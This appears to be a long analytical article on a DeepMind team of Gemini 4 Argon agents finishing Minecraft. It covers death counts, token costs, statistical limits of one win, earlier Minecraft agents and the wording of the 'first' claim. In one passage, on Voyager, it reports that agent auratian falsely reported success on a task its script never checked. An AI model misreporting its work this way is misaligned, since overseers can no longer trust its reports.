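Neither DeepMind's paper nor Google's August post on Teamwork, its system for running teams of agents for hours or days, gives results for a single agent with the same budget. Google (2026) reported in the post that teams using Gemini 3.7 Flash had solved seven open problems in mathematics and computer science and built a processor simulator that could start an operating system.

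For Minecraft, the comparison would need several runs of each kind, because terrain and luck vary. One set would give a single player the same total tokens as the team, and another would give four players separate worlds and count the first to kill the dragon. A third would put four players in one world without chat or shared notes. If this third group did as well as the original team, the benefit would have come from having four characters in the world, and the messages would have added little.

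## Deaths, cost and what one run can show

The players' characters died 605 times in 27 hours and 14 minutes, or about 22 times an hour. Each player died once every eleven minutes on average, so the average life lasted four or five programs.

Monsters caused most of the deaths, according to Faldor and colleagues' breakdown of the server log. The dragon caused 69, about one in nine, although the team spent half the run trying to kill it. Characters also died by burning, by drowning, and by jumping into the void to reset the dragon.

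The log could also be used to work out how many characters died because their agents were slow. Characters stood idle between programs for about 60 per cent of the time. If far more than 60 per cent of the deaths came in these gaps, a faster model would have kept its character alive for longer with the same tactics, but if most came while a program was running, the programs were at fault. Faldor and colleagues don't report how many deaths came at each time.

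### Cheap deaths and expensive ones

Most deaths probably set the team back only slightly. A character respawns with full health and a full hunger bar, and its agent keeps its notes and its knowledge of what went wrong. If the character was carrying only dirt and a stone pickaxe, the main loss is the time it takes to walk back.

The agents lost only a modest amount of time returning to the dragon fight. If they had to sprint from the village to the stronghold after each of the 69 deaths to the dragon, at almost four minutes a trip, they spent about four and a half of roughly 55 player-hours in that part of the run on the way back. If they had respawned in beds next to the portal, they would have lost almost no time.

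Some deaths lost hours of work because the character was carrying items that had taken that long to collect. janesick lost twelve portions of blaze powder this way, and auratian would have lost the twelve eyes if bulicame had not picked them up. The total of 605 counts these deaths the same as ones that lost only a few blocks of dirt. Hours of work lost would be a better measure, and someone could estimate them from the programs' recorded output.

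If each player died at a steady rate of 5.55 times an hour in Hardcore mode, where death is final, a character would have a probability of e^(−5.55), or about 0.4 per cent, of surviving its first hour. The agents might have been more careful under those rules, but a run in which they lost so little by dying can't show whether they could have stayed alive.

### What Easy difficulty changed

On Easy, Minecraft halves the damage of most monster attacks and adds one point, unless that would make the attack stronger than on Normal. On Hard, it multiplies the damage by one and a half. An Enderman's blow takes 4.5 health points on Easy, 7 on Normal and 10.5 on Hard, so an Enderman kills an unarmoured character in five, three and two blows respectively. The difference is smaller for weak monsters such as zombies, which need eight, seven and five blows.

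Surviving two more blows can matter a great deal to an agent that reacts slowly, because its program may have time to finish and the agent may have time to read that something is attacking.

Hunger is also milder on Easy. A starving character stops losing health at ten points on Easy and at one point on Normal, but dies on Hard. Drowning, lava and the void are equally deadly on every setting.

The run would probably have taken longer on normal difficulty but still been possible, since the team could replace almost anything it lost. The worst effect might have been on the blaze powder, because a character had to survive a whole journey for the powder to count.

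### The bill

The four players made about 24,000 model calls before the win, processing about 1.35 billion input tokens and generating 16 million output tokens. Four million of the output tokens were thinking tokens, in which the model reasons before it answers. An average call had about 56,000 input tokens and fewer than 700 output tokens.

The input is so large because a language model keeps nothing between calls. With each call, the agent has to resend its instructions, its earlier programs and their results, with a little new text at the end. Google's service can cache the processed form of the repeated part, and charges much less for reading it from there. The cache supplied 91 per cent of the players' input.

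Google Cloud lists an introductory price for Argon that ran through 30 November 2026 and a standard price, twice as high, from 1 December. Thinking tokens cost the same as other output. The costs in the table are these prices multiplied by the players' token counts.

| | Tokens (millions) | Introductory price per million | Cost | Standard price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 121.5 | $2.00 | $243 | $4.00 | $486 |
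| Input from the cache | 1,228.5 | $0.10 | $123 | $0.20 | $246 |
| Output | 16 | $10.00 | $160 | $20.00 | $320 |
| Total | 1,366 | | $526 | | $1,052 |

Faldor and colleagues give totals of about $520 and $1,040. Rounding explains the gap, because changing the share from the cache by half a percentage point moves the introductory total by about $13.

Without the cache, the same tokens would have cost about $2,860 at the introductory price. New input is still the largest part of the cost, although it makes up only 9 per cent of all input tokens. At the introductory price, the team's work cost about 19 cents per program, or a little under $5 for each hour one player spent in the game.

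The whole session cost about $810 at the introductory price and $1,620 at the standard one. This includes the Observer's tokens and a further day of activity after the dragon died, which together added $290 at the introductory price. Faldor and colleagues don't divide that amount between the two, so the experiment up to the win, including the Observer, cost between $520 and $810.

Tom's Hardware put the $520 figure in its headline, but a team repeating the run now would pay the higher price. *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End* (Faisal, 2026) confirmed that the increase took effect on 1 December.

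These figures don't show what Google spent. The cost of serving a model depends on chips, electricity and how fully the company uses its data centres, and it did not double overnight when the price did. Google sells the same tokens at half the standard price to customers who accept delays and at 1.8 times that price to those who want priority, so the players' tokens could cost from about $520 to $1,870 today. The estimates leave out the agents' cloud machines, the game server, the researchers' time and the far larger expense of training Argon.

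### How the run compares with people

The team took 109 player-hours, 2.4 times the median of 45 hours that HowLongToBeat lists for people. The players' programs were running for about 44 of the 109 hours, so much of the difference comes from characters waiting for their agents.

The 45-hour figure is rough. The site relies on times its users submit, and Spritecell's *Game Lengths Background* (2020), a blogger's study, notes that most people don't submit times for doing the bare minimum. Many of the users who submitted times presumably also knew less about the game at the start than Argon did.

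The speedrun record is misleading as a comparison in the other direction. At 6 minutes 39 seconds on a random seed, it is about 245 times as fast as the agents' run, but it is the best of a very large number of attempts by people who have practised for years. *The RSG speedrunning record is broken with the world's first sub-7-minute time* (Rhubarb, 2025) described an earlier record of 6 minutes 50 seconds, which a player called Lowkey set after more than a year of near misses by several runners. In March 2026, *Minecraft Speedrun WR Explained for 2026 Players* (ice, 2026) still listed Lowkey's time as the record.

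Luck played a large part in Lowkey's run. Lowkey found 17 iron ingots in a buried chest within seconds, and got six blaze rods from the first six blazes. A blaze drops a rod about half the time, so the chance of six in a row is about one in 64, or 1.6 per cent. (Rhubarb gives 0.015625 per cent, which misplaces the decimal point.) Lowkey then spent 54 seconds in the End, compared with 13 hours and 41 minutes for DeepMind's team.

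A speedrunner who gets a bad world can abandon it and generate another, and *Minecraft: Java Edition Speedrunning Rules*, the rulebook for record attempts, allows software that speeds up resetting. The agents had to finish the world they were given. The rulebook also allows Easy difficulty, so DeepMind's setting was no easier than the one available to record holders. The agents could, however, recover from deaths that could ruin a record attempt. In June 2025, a runner called Skycrab had killed the dragon and was on course for 6 minutes 17 seconds when an Enderman killed his character just before the finish.

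The rulebook's category for teams of four on a random seed matches the agents' situation better than the solo record does. An even closer comparison would be four ordinary players who have read the guides and have the same single goal and chat, but Faldor and colleagues did not test any people.

### Six server restarts

The game server's six restarts took up about 1.2 per cent of the total time, but they could also undo play. The server saved the world every five minutes and went back to the latest save after a failure, so each failure could erase up to five minutes of play, or two and a half on average if it came at a random moment. Over six restarts, the loss would average about 15 minutes and be at most 30.

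Losing those minutes could help the team. If a character had just dropped its items into lava, it would have them again in the restored world. The agents ran on other machines and kept their memories, so they would also know what was about to go wrong. Players reload saved games after mistakes for the same reason. A restart in the second half of the run might also have freed a stuck dragon, since it reloads the End, as the team's jump into the void did.

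A restart could equally hurt the agents by undoing a successful trip with blaze powder. An agent's notes might then list items in a chest that was empty again.

Neither effect can have been large on average. At the team's usual rate, there would have been about six deaths in 15 minutes, or 1 per cent of the total. A single well-timed restart could still have saved something vital, such as a full set of eyes of ender. Faldor and colleagues mark the restarts on a timeline of the run but don't describe what each one undid. A reader with the server log could check whether any restart came soon after a major loss.

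### One success in one attempt

The run was the first that DeepMind launched, so the win was not selected from several attempts. A laboratory that launches many runs and reports only the best one can make an unreliable system look good. For example, a team that wins 5 per cent of the time has a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^20) of winning at least once in 20 attempts.

Some selection bias may remain, since a failed first attempt might never have led to a paper. Even without that bias, one attempt is little evidence of how often others would succeed.

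Suppose the team's true chance of winning is p. The chance of one win in one run is then also p. By the usual 95 per cent standard, a value of p is too low to believe if it would produce a result this good less than 5 per cent of the time. One win in one run therefore rules out only success rates below 5 per cent. (This is a one-sided test. The two-sided version, which also allows for rates that are too high, lowers the limit to 2.5 per cent.)

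If the team won all of n independent runs, the chance of that would be p multiplied by itself n times, and the lowest believable rate would be

0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all of them won | Lowest success rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

Failures widen the range again. Eight wins in ten runs would leave rates as low as 49 per cent open.

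The 5 per cent is a lower limit, and a best guess would be much higher. Someone who initially considered every success rate equally likely would now put the chance of a second win at two in three. The run also supports some optimism because the team recovered from repeated setbacks, and its bridges, shelters and notes survived each death. This makes the win stronger evidence than one that depended on a single lucky moment.

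A success rate also needs a time limit. DeepMind set none, and a team that can die any number of times might eventually win in most worlds if someone keeps paying for tokens. The share of runs that finish within, say, 48 hours would be a more useful figure. Finishing times probably vary widely, given how much time this team lost over the crystals alone.

Ten runs would be enough to tell a fairly reliable system from one that usually fails. If the true success rate were about 80 per cent, 20 runs would give an estimate within roughly 18 percentage points either way, and 100 runs would give one within 8. Twenty runs would cost about $21,000 at the standard price if each used as many tokens as the 27-hour run.

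## Earlier Minecraft agents and the claim to be first

A claim to be first needs only one win, though one win is weak evidence of reliability. Faldor and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, the run was the "first end-to-end autonomous completion of Minecraft by AI agents". They add that the agents used only the standard Mineflayer library, without a pre-scouted seed or other game-specific tools written by humans. The claim depends heavily on these conditions, because their paper also cites two other AI projects that had recently killed the dragon, and hobbyists had written bots that could do it years before.

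### Agents that learned to find diamonds

For years, researchers tried to get agents to obtain a single diamond, a much nearer goal than the dragon. Players don't need a diamond to reach the dragon, but to get one they have to make a series of tools in the right order, ending with an iron pickaxe.

In 2019, the MineRL research project held a competition to train an agent that could obtain a diamond. The organisers released recordings of people playing, totalling more than 60 million steps. Each agent could practise for at most eight million steps, or about 111 hours at 20 steps a second. DeepMind's four agents played for almost the same time, 109 hours in total. No entrant's agent found a diamond.

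OpenAI's Video PreTraining (2022) used Minecraft videos from the internet, which show the screen but not which keys the player pressed. OpenAI paid people to play for about 2,000 hours while software recorded their keys and mouse, and used the recordings to train a model that could infer the key presses from video. It used this model to label about 70,000 hours of online video, then trained an agent to imitate the players. After further training by trial and error, the agent made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 per cent of its ten-minute attempts.

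DreamerV3, an agent developed by Danijar Hafner and others, learned to collect diamonds without human examples. It built a world model, which predicts the result of each action, and learned from those predictions as well as from the game. The researchers rewarded it for each new item on the way to a diamond. According to Scientific American, they reset the game every 30 minutes so that the agent would learn general rules rather than one world. DreamerV3 took about nine days of continuous play to find a diamond.

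The researchers also made mining easier by setting a minimum number of hits each time the agent chose to mine, as heise online's *Study* describes. Breaking stone with a wooden pickaxe takes 23 steps of the game's clock, and the block recovers if the character stops. An untrained agent that chose at random whether to hit at each step, with even odds, would hit 23 times in a row only once in about 8.4 million tries (2^23), so without help it might never have discovered that mining works.

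Dreamer 4 (2025), from Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, learned from about 2,500 hours of recorded play. During training it practised only in its world model and never played the game itself. In hour-long tests in the real game, it made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent of attempts and obtained a diamond in 0.7 per cent.

The Argon agents did better, getting diamonds within two hours, but they had less to learn. Dreamer 4 had to work from the screen image, as SIMA 2 does, and learn how to walk, aim and open menus. Mineflayer handled most of that for the Argon agents, and Argon's training text covered the rest.

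In 2022, MineDojo, the collection of Minecraft challenges that SIMA 2's developers later used, listed killing the dragon as one of its "moonshot" goals, for an agent starting with bare hands in a fresh world. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist who had worked on Video PreTraining, told Scientific American that killing it was an even bigger target than diamonds.

### Voyager and the skill library

Linxi "Jim" Fan, who led MineDojo, also worked on Voyager (2023), the closest predecessor to DeepMind's agents. Voyager used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write JavaScript programs for Mineflayer and kept the ones that worked.

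Voyager's instructions were to discover as many different things as possible, with no final goal such as killing the dragon. In the NVIDIA podcast interview *A Mine-Blowing Breakthrough*, Fan called Minecraft the "perfect primordial soup" for his research on open-ended agents, which keep finding new things to do.

It worked in a cycle:

1. GPT-4 read a description of the character's situation, including its inventory, surroundings, health and past tasks, and proposed a new task of suitable difficulty. The researchers called this the automatic curriculum.
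2. Voyager searched its skill library for up to five saved programs whose descriptions resembled the task.
3. GPT-4 wrote a new program, which could call the saved ones, and Voyager ran it in the game.
4. GPT-4 received any errors and messages from the game, while a separate GPT-4 call judged whether the character had completed the task and, if not, suggested what to change.
5. If the program succeeded, Voyager saved it in the library with a short description. If it still failed after four rounds, Voyager moved on to another task.

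If Voyager has already learned to mine and smelt iron, a later program for making an iron pickaxe can call both skills and add only the crafting step. The library grows this way without any change to GPT-4.

In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager obtained 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as earlier methods. It made a diamond tool in one of three trials. When the researchers removed the separate check of whether a task had succeeded, Voyager discovered 73 per cent fewer items. When they replaced the automatic curriculum with random tasks, it discovered 93 per cent fewer.

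The first of those results is relevant to auratian's false report of success. DeepMind's harness had no separate judge, and DeepMind only instructed the agents to verify their own results. A more capable model can presumably do much of this checking itself, but auratian's script lacked a check, which shows that the model sometimes didn't.

DeepMind's players also had no human-designed curriculum or skill library. They chose their own tasks and used their helper functions and notes in place of the library. The two systems are structured differently because models improved over three years. Voyager's researchers had to build the planning, storage and checking around GPT-4, while Argon could manage all three within a general-purpose coding agent.

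Voyager's researchers also protected it from much of what slowed DeepMind's run. Its software paused the game while GPT-4 generated a response, and let the character keep its items when it died. Pausing would have prevented DeepMind's characters from standing defenceless for 60 per cent of the time, and keeping items would have let janesick come back to life with its twelve portions of blaze powder. Voyager also started with human-written functions for jobs such as mining a block, smelting an item and killing a creature.

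### Planners after Voyager

Other researchers gave the language model less programming to do. *Ghost in the Minecraft*, the agent that had built a Nether portal three years before DeepMind's run, appeared in the same month as Voyager. Its language model broke each goal into smaller ones and chose from a fixed set of actions, such as mining or crafting, which the researchers' scripts then carried out. The agent obtained a diamond in 67.5 per cent of attempts and, across all its runs, collected all 262 Overworld items on the researchers' list.

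That rate is nearly a hundred times Dreamer 4's, but Dreamer 4 had to learn which mouse movements would break a block, while *Ghost in the Minecraft* could choose the action "mine". The more of the work people build into an agent's actions, the more its score depends on those actions.

JARVIS-1, also from 2023, moved back towards the way people play. Its planner was a model that could interpret images as well as text, and a separate controller turned each step of the plan into key presses and mouse movements. It stored plans that had worked, along with the scenes where they had worked, and looked them up in similar situations.

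On Wizwand's leaderboard *Long-horizon tasks on Minecraft Diamond*, JARVIS-1 has a success rate of 7.69 per cent. EvoAgent, a successor from February 2025 that keeps updating a world model as it plays, leads with 17.36 per cent. Optimus-1, another agent with a memory, scored 9.3 per cent, and DreamerV3 scored 4.73 per cent. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, never succeeded without such a system around it. All the entries have the date of EvoAgent's release, so they probably come from a single comparison by its developers, which makes them easier to compare with one another than with rates from other papers.

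Faldor and colleagues write that the long tasks reported for this family of agents centre on the Overworld's tools, such as diamond ones. An agent that can make diamond tools less than a fifth of the time is very unlikely to go on to collect blaze rods, ender pearls and eyes of ender. If it had, for example, a 17 per cent chance of passing each of five equally hard stages, it would pass all five about once in 7,000 attempts. The comparison is a little unfair to the earlier agents, because their tests had time limits and DeepMind's agents could try again after every death.

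### GPT-6 Astra and the Creeper

By September 2026, a general language model could get much further. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra into a Minecraft world for 141 hours and told it to finish the game. In *Jeden Creeper wystarczył, by zatrzymać GPT-6 Astra*, a report for the Polish gaming site gram.pl, Petryszyn (2026) writes that Astra built a blaze farm, collected six blaze rods, found a warped forest, killed more than six Endermen and gathered three ender pearls.

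That was enough blaze powder for the twelve eyes of ender in the portal, but Astra still needed nine more ender pearls. DeepMind's team had its first blaze rods after a little over four hours and 15 pearls after five and a half.

Astra then lost the valuable items it had stored in a chest when a Creeper, a monster that sneaks up on characters and explodes, destroyed the chest and Astra's bed. Astra discovered the loss only later, "on a coincidentally rainy day", according to the Vals AI record Warwick quotes in Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*. It went on to farm potatoes for several hours.

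A chest is normally the safest place for items, and DeepMind's team kept its pearls in one for more than five hours. But a chest near a place where monsters appear needs walls and light around it. If an explosion breaks the chest, any surviving contents drop to the ground and vanish after five minutes unless someone picks them up. A team of four is more likely to have a player nearby, though a Creeper could have destroyed the DeepMind team's chest just as easily.

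Tom's Hardware overstates the setback when it writes that losing the bed effectively reset Astra's progress to zero. The blaze farm was still standing, and an agent that had saved its location could have gone back for more rods. Astra's behaviour also has more ordinary explanations than the sadness, defeat or frustration described in both reports. A character that has lost everything needs food, and farming is a reasonable first step. Astra may also have lost track of the larger plan and carried on with a task that kept succeeding. DeepMind's players suffered heavy losses too, but they had notes and three teammates to remind them of the team's goal.

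In the test, Astra, a leading model, failed to finish the game in 141 hours of play, considerably more than the four Argon agents' combined total. This doesn't show that Argon is a better model, since Astra played alone and with different software around it.

Vals AI reported that Astra had got further in Minecraft than any previous AI system. Tom's Hardware published the story on 16 September, one day after another AI agent killed the dragon.

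### One agent with 37 tools

That agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and played alone on Normal difficulty. A community project, AI Bengineering, gave it 37 high-level Minecraft tools. Faldor and colleagues date the winning run to 15 September 2026. They cite the project's code repository, "Mine AI MCP: beating Minecraft with an LLM agent", and a public dataset.

MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard way for language models to use outside tools. The model names a tool and fills in details such as a type of block. A prewritten program then carries out the action and returns the result to the model as text. The agent can play the whole game this way without writing any code.

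Glama, a directory of such tools, describes a different Minecraft project that gives some idea of what they can do. One of its tools mines a block and picks up what it drops. Others operate a furnace, shoot a bow, harvest crops or trade with a villager. When an action fails, the tool returns an error message that suggests what to do next.

DeepMind's players had to write, test and repair their own code for tasks like these. They also had to discover a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting during the run, whereas a person writing a crafting tool can find and fix the problem beforehand. By the end, the players had built 42 helper functions, about as many as AI Bengineering's 37 tools. Many of the helpers were probably much simpler than those tools; one, for example, only counted items.

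How much the 37 tools helped depends on what "high-level" means. A tool that collects one block leaves the strategy to the agent, while one that finds a Nether fortress and returns with blaze rods would contain much of the strategy. Faldor and colleagues don't describe the individual tools or report how long the run took or how often the character died.

The agent also worked alone, so it couldn't collect ender pearls while a teammate looked for a fortress, and when it died, there was no teammate 8 metres away to pick up its eyes of ender. But it never had to wait for anyone to read a message.

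### A chosen world without monsters

The other project, by a developer named Malde, paired a planner with an action-selection model. In such systems, the planner sets the next goal, such as getting iron, and the second model selects actions to reach it. This split can help an agent keep up with the game, because a small model can select actions quickly while a larger one plans more slowly.

Malde's repository, dated 20 September 2026, is titled "Astra and JEV Minecraft agent", which suggests that GPT-6 Astra was the planner. If so, the model that had stalled at three pearls in Vals AI's test was part of a system that killed the dragon within a few weeks of that test. However, Malde's agent played under very different conditions, on Peaceful difficulty and a fixed seed that speedrunners use.

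Peaceful changes more than the fighting. Blazes don't appear, so a player can't collect the rods for Eyes of Ender in the usual way. But a portal to the End can come with eyes already in it. Each of the twelve blocks in its frame has a one in ten chance of holding an eye when the game generates the world, so the chance that all twelve do is

0.1^12 = 1 in a trillion

A player in a random world can ignore the chance of finding a complete portal, but someone choosing a seed can look for a world that has one. Faldor and colleagues don't mention whether Malde's seed does. If it does, the agent could skip the Nether, the pearls and the eyes. DeepMind's four agents spent about nine hours on those stages, about a third of their run.

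The dragon still appears on Peaceful, and its crystals still heal it, but its blows do no damage. A character can still fall from a pillar or into the void. Playing on Peaceful would have prevented nearly all of the 69 deaths that the dragon caused in DeepMind's run, and the agent could take as long as it liked to destroy the crystals.

Malde's result is therefore the weakest challenge to DeepMind's claim. It shows that an AI system can complete the final part of the game, but only on a known map and without the stages that were hardest for the other agents.

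### Bots that people scripted

Hobbyists had solved the problem with scripted bots, which follow rules that a programmer has written for every stage and use no language model or learning. The best-known example is AltoClef, an open-source program that controls a character with the help of Baritone, a route-finding tool. Its developers date its first unaided completion of Minecraft to May 2021, more than five years before DeepMind's paper.

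AltoClef works backwards from the goal. To make an Eye of Ender, it needs blaze powder and a pearl. If it has no powder, it needs a blaze rod, and to get one it has to find a fortress. The programmers specified these dependencies and wrote a routine for each one. The bot checks its situation many times a second and switches to the most urgent task, so it can run from a monster at once, which DeepMind's agents usually could not do.

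Sportskeeda describes another bot, posted by a Reddit user called Yanniway, that kills the dragon automatically. If the character is carrying enough beds, the bot uses them as bombs, because beds explode in the End. Otherwise it climbs the obsidian towers and destroys the crystals, the plan that DeepMind's team took seven and a half hours to arrive at. Sportskeeda's account covers only the fight, so it doesn't show whether the bot could play the rest of the game.

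A scripted bot can handle only what its programmers thought of, but that can be enough for a game as well understood as Minecraft. The programmers put their knowledge directly into the code, while a language model may fail to apply the same advice when it matters, even if that advice was in its training data.

Whether a scripted bot counts as AI depends partly on how the term is used. Game developers have called the code behind computer-controlled opponents AI for decades, and by that standard AltoClef finished Minecraft first. Faldor and colleagues cite no scripted bots and evidently mean systems that work out for themselves what to do. The distinction is sensible, but a reader who sees only the words "AI agents" could easily miss it.

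### The claim, word by word

The table compares the three dragon kills that involved AI models.

| | AI Bengineering | Malde | DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Run on 15 September 2026 | Repository created 20 September 2026 | Paper of 15 October 2026 |
| Agents | One | A planner and an action-selection model | Four |
| Difficulty | Normal | Peaceful | Easy |
| Seed | Not given | Fixed speedrun seed | Random |
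| Human-written game tools | 37 high-level tools | Not given | Mineflayer and its route-finding plugin |
| How the AI acts | Calls ready-made tools | Selects actions | Writes JavaScript programs |
| Evidence | Public code and dataset | Public code | Paper with extracts from programs and chat |

"Not given" means that Faldor and colleagues don't state the detail in their comparison.

The claim fails without its qualifiers. Faldor and colleagues describe both community projects as "end-to-end dragon kills" and don't suggest that a person helped either system. They also define completing Minecraft as killing the dragon, so nothing in "end-to-end autonomous completion of Minecraft" excludes AI Bengineering's agent.

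The order of events isn't quite certain, because Faldor and colleagues don't date their run. DeepMind had access to Argon before its release and could have done the run before 15 September. But the paper doesn't claim this, and it defends the word "first" on the basis of what the agents were given.

It therefore matters whether readers take the qualifiers as part of the claim. In the abstract, a comma separates them from the word "first", so a reader can take the sentence to mean that no AI agents had completed Minecraft before, and that these happened to do it with only the standard library. The intended meaning must be that no AI agents had done it under these conditions. The subheading of Hawking's report for Gizmodo uses the first half of the sentence and omits the conditions.

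The condition about seeds rules out Malde's run. The condition about human-written tools rules out AltoClef, and it is the only one that clearly rules out AI Bengineering's run, whose seed isn't given. Without the condition about tools, DeepMind's claim to be first would have been wrong.

The route-finding plugin isn't part of the standard library, so a more accurate claim would be that DeepMind reported the first known case of AI agents finishing Minecraft in an unscouted world while writing all their own game code on top of Mineflayer and a free route-finding plugin. No earlier agent described here is known to have done this.

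### Whether the conditions matter

A narrow claim to be first can be worthless, since almost any achievement is unique if described in enough detail. The conditions on DeepMind's claim are more meaningful because they concern who did the work.

People who write tools for an agent decide in advance which problems it will face. They know that the character must pick up what it mines and that crafting can fail, and they can write the tools to handle both. A tool is also reliable from the start, while 22 per cent of the programs DeepMind's players wrote ended in an error. Ready-made tools therefore make it much harder to find out whether an agent can succeed at a long task for which nobody has prepared it.

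The same argument applies to the seed, though with less force. PCGamesN's *A glimpse into the unpredictable world of Minecraft speedrunning* (2019) explains that runners on random seeds have to improvise in unfamiliar worlds to find pearls and blaze rods. DeepMind's team took an hour and a quarter to find the fortress after the portal opened, and a little over two and a half hours to complete the stronghold stage. Knowing both locations in advance would have saved at most about 14 per cent of the run. A seed chosen to put the fortress right next to the portal could have saved more, because carrying the powder home took so long.

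The strongest reply is that DeepMind's agents also had human-written tools, Mineflayer and the plugin, so the phrase "only the standard library" makes the boundary sound sharper than it is. A tool that collects a block may do little more than call a few Mineflayer functions in a row, so the difference between the two projects could be anything from a small convenience to most of the strategy.

AI Bengineering's agent also faced the harder game. Monsters do more damage on Normal, so an agent that reacts slowly has less time to escape. The agent played alone, so it had no teammates to hold a position, share a chest or continue the fight if it died, all of which DeepMind's agents needed at some point.

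But a good tool can make up for the extra difficulty of playing on Normal. If a combat tool retreats automatically when the character's health is low, without waiting for the model to respond, the character may be safer on Normal than DeepMind's players were on Easy. Those players could survive two more blows from an Enderman than they could have on Normal, but they still had to write their own code. DeepMind's agents did more of the work themselves, although AI Bengineering's agent probably won the harder game.

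Researchers could separate the two by giving a single Claude Opus 5 agent only Mineflayer and the plugin on Normal difficulty, and giving four Argon agents the 37 tools. If the Claude agent still won in a reasonable time, the tools would have made little difference and DeepMind's main condition would matter much less. If it got stuck in the Nether while the Argon team finished in a few hours, the condition would belong in the claim. AI Bengineering's code is public, so researchers outside both projects could run the test.

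## Comparison with AlphaGo, AlphaStar and NetHack, and the public response

Google DeepMind was well known for winning games long before Minecraft. *Gemini 4 logra lo imposible y termina 'Minecraft' sin ayuda humana* (Miranda, 2026), a report for the technology site Hipertextual, begins with AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, and presents Gemini 4 as its successor. But DeepMind built its earlier programs to beat the best human players at a single game, whereas the Argon players were general-purpose agents that completed a game many ordinary players have finished.

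### AlphaGo and AlphaStar

AlphaGo played Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones. DeepMind trained a neural network to predict the moves strong human players made in about 30 million positions, then improved it by having it play against versions of itself. A second network learned to estimate who was winning. During a game, AlphaGo used both networks to search through possible sequences of moves.

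AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none and won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs, according to DeepMind's 2016 paper in Nature. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

In StarCraft II, players build bases and armies in real time and can't see most of what their opponent is doing. DeepMind trained AlphaStar on 971,000 recorded games between people. AlphaStar then trained for 44 days in a league of agents, some of which trained only to find weaknesses in the others. According to DeepMind's 2019 Nature paper, AlphaStar played anonymously against people on the game's official servers and reached Grandmaster, the game's highest rank, with a rating above that of 99.8 per cent of ranked players.

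| | AlphaGo | AlphaStar | Argon players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Professional players and other programs | People on the official servers | A dragon that follows fixed rules |
| Training for the game | Human games, then self-play | Human games, then a league of agents | No practice, but general training data that covered Minecraft |
| Interface | The board as numbers | Data on units and terrain, with a camera to move | Text, including data on hidden blocks |
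| Games | 5 against Fan Hui, 5 against Lee Sedol | 90 by the final version | 1 |
| Standard reached | Beat one of the world's best players | Top 0.2 per cent of ranked players | Completed a goal that ordinary players complete |

The biggest difference is the opponent. A person who is losing can try something new, as Lee Sedol did when he won the fourth game with a move to which AlphaGo had assigned a very low probability. The Ender Dragon never changes its approach, so a method that works against it once will usually work again. The Argon agents could keep fighting it for almost 14 hours because it did not adapt to them.

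The earlier results are also much better evidence of reliability. At 95 per cent confidence, a single win rules out only success rates below 5 per cent, while AlphaGo's five wins in five games against Fan Hui rule out rates below 55 per cent.

None of the three systems used screen images as input. This makes little difference in Go, where both players see the whole board, but it mattered in StarCraft. In December 2018, a version of AlphaStar that could take in the whole visible map at once beat the professional player Grzegorz Komincz 5–0. A month later, Komincz beat a version that had to move a camera around the map. For the Nature paper, DeepMind kept the camera and limited AlphaStar to 22 actions in any five seconds, so that it couldn't win just by being faster than people.

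DeepMind set no such limits on the Minecraft agents, which could find ore through solid rock. They were too slow rather than too fast, since their characters stood idle while the model was thinking.

The Argon players' advantage over AlphaGo and AlphaStar was their generality. The earlier systems showed how well a system can play after training for one game (Go and StarCraft, respectively), but neither could play the other's game. For Minecraft, DeepMind used the same coding agent that it uses for software work and gave it one paragraph about the objective, so the run is evidence of how widely a model can apply what it knows.

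### NetHack

Other language models that have finished games are a closer comparison. On 21 September 2026, just over three weeks before DeepMind's paper, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won NetHack, a dungeon game displayed in text characters. Kenny (2026) wrote in *An LLM Beat NetHack* that, to his knowledge, this was the first recorded win by a language-model agent.

To win NetHack, a character has to reach the bottom of a dungeon, take the Amulet of Yendor from a high priest and carry it back up. It must then cross several other worlds and offer the amulet to its god, which players call ascending. Death is permanent, and the next attempt starts in a new dungeon.

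Astra played a dwarven Valkyrie and won after 37,140 game turns, on its third attempt. Kenny had spent months building software to help language models play and had expected success to depend on a carefully designed harness. But Astra built the harness itself, and Kenny neither wrote nor read any of the code.

That harness resembled the Minecraft players' setup. It gave Astra a text terminal with some added structure, let it send actions in batches and provided helper code for tedious jobs. Astra kept its memory in files instead of one long conversation. Kenny describes the run as open book, "including the source", so Astra could also consult the game's own code, an advantage DeepMind doesn't report for its players.

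Astra played on Hardfought, a public NetHack server that published a record of the winning game, so anyone can check that record without relying on Kenny. DeepMind's evidence, by contrast, comes from a server it ran itself.

In *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026) of Antithesis, a software-testing company, describe earlier wins by bots and AI agents, including Astra's, as narrow escapes that relied on lucky dungeons and beginner-friendly characters. Their own system finds a way to win within five minutes on nearly 80 per cent of seeds. The median time on those seeds is under two minutes.

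In the Antithesis system, AI agents partly describe how to play, and the software fills in the rest by searching many possible continuations for one that wins. If one continuation ends in death, the search can carry on from another. Astra could not undo its moves, so the two wins demonstrate different abilities, even though the game is the same.

Minecraft's rules put DeepMind's players somewhere in between. They couldn't rewind a mistake, but none of their 605 deaths ended the attempt.

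### Pokémon and Portal

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had already completed a long role-playing game from the 1990s, Pokémon Blue, in May 2025, with a great deal of human help in the harness. The developer who ran it labelled the tiles of the game's maps, including doorways and ladders. He also set up separate copies of Gemini, with narrower instructions, to find routes, solve boulder puzzles and criticise the current plan.

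He also kept improving the instructions during the run. At one point they included a reminder to use Surf, the move that carries a character over water, on long routes with water in the middle. Critics called such changes a form of cheating, because a person who sees where the model is stuck and adds a hint has solved part of the game for it. A second run addressed part of that objection by using the finished harness without further changes. It took about 406 hours, half as long as the first.

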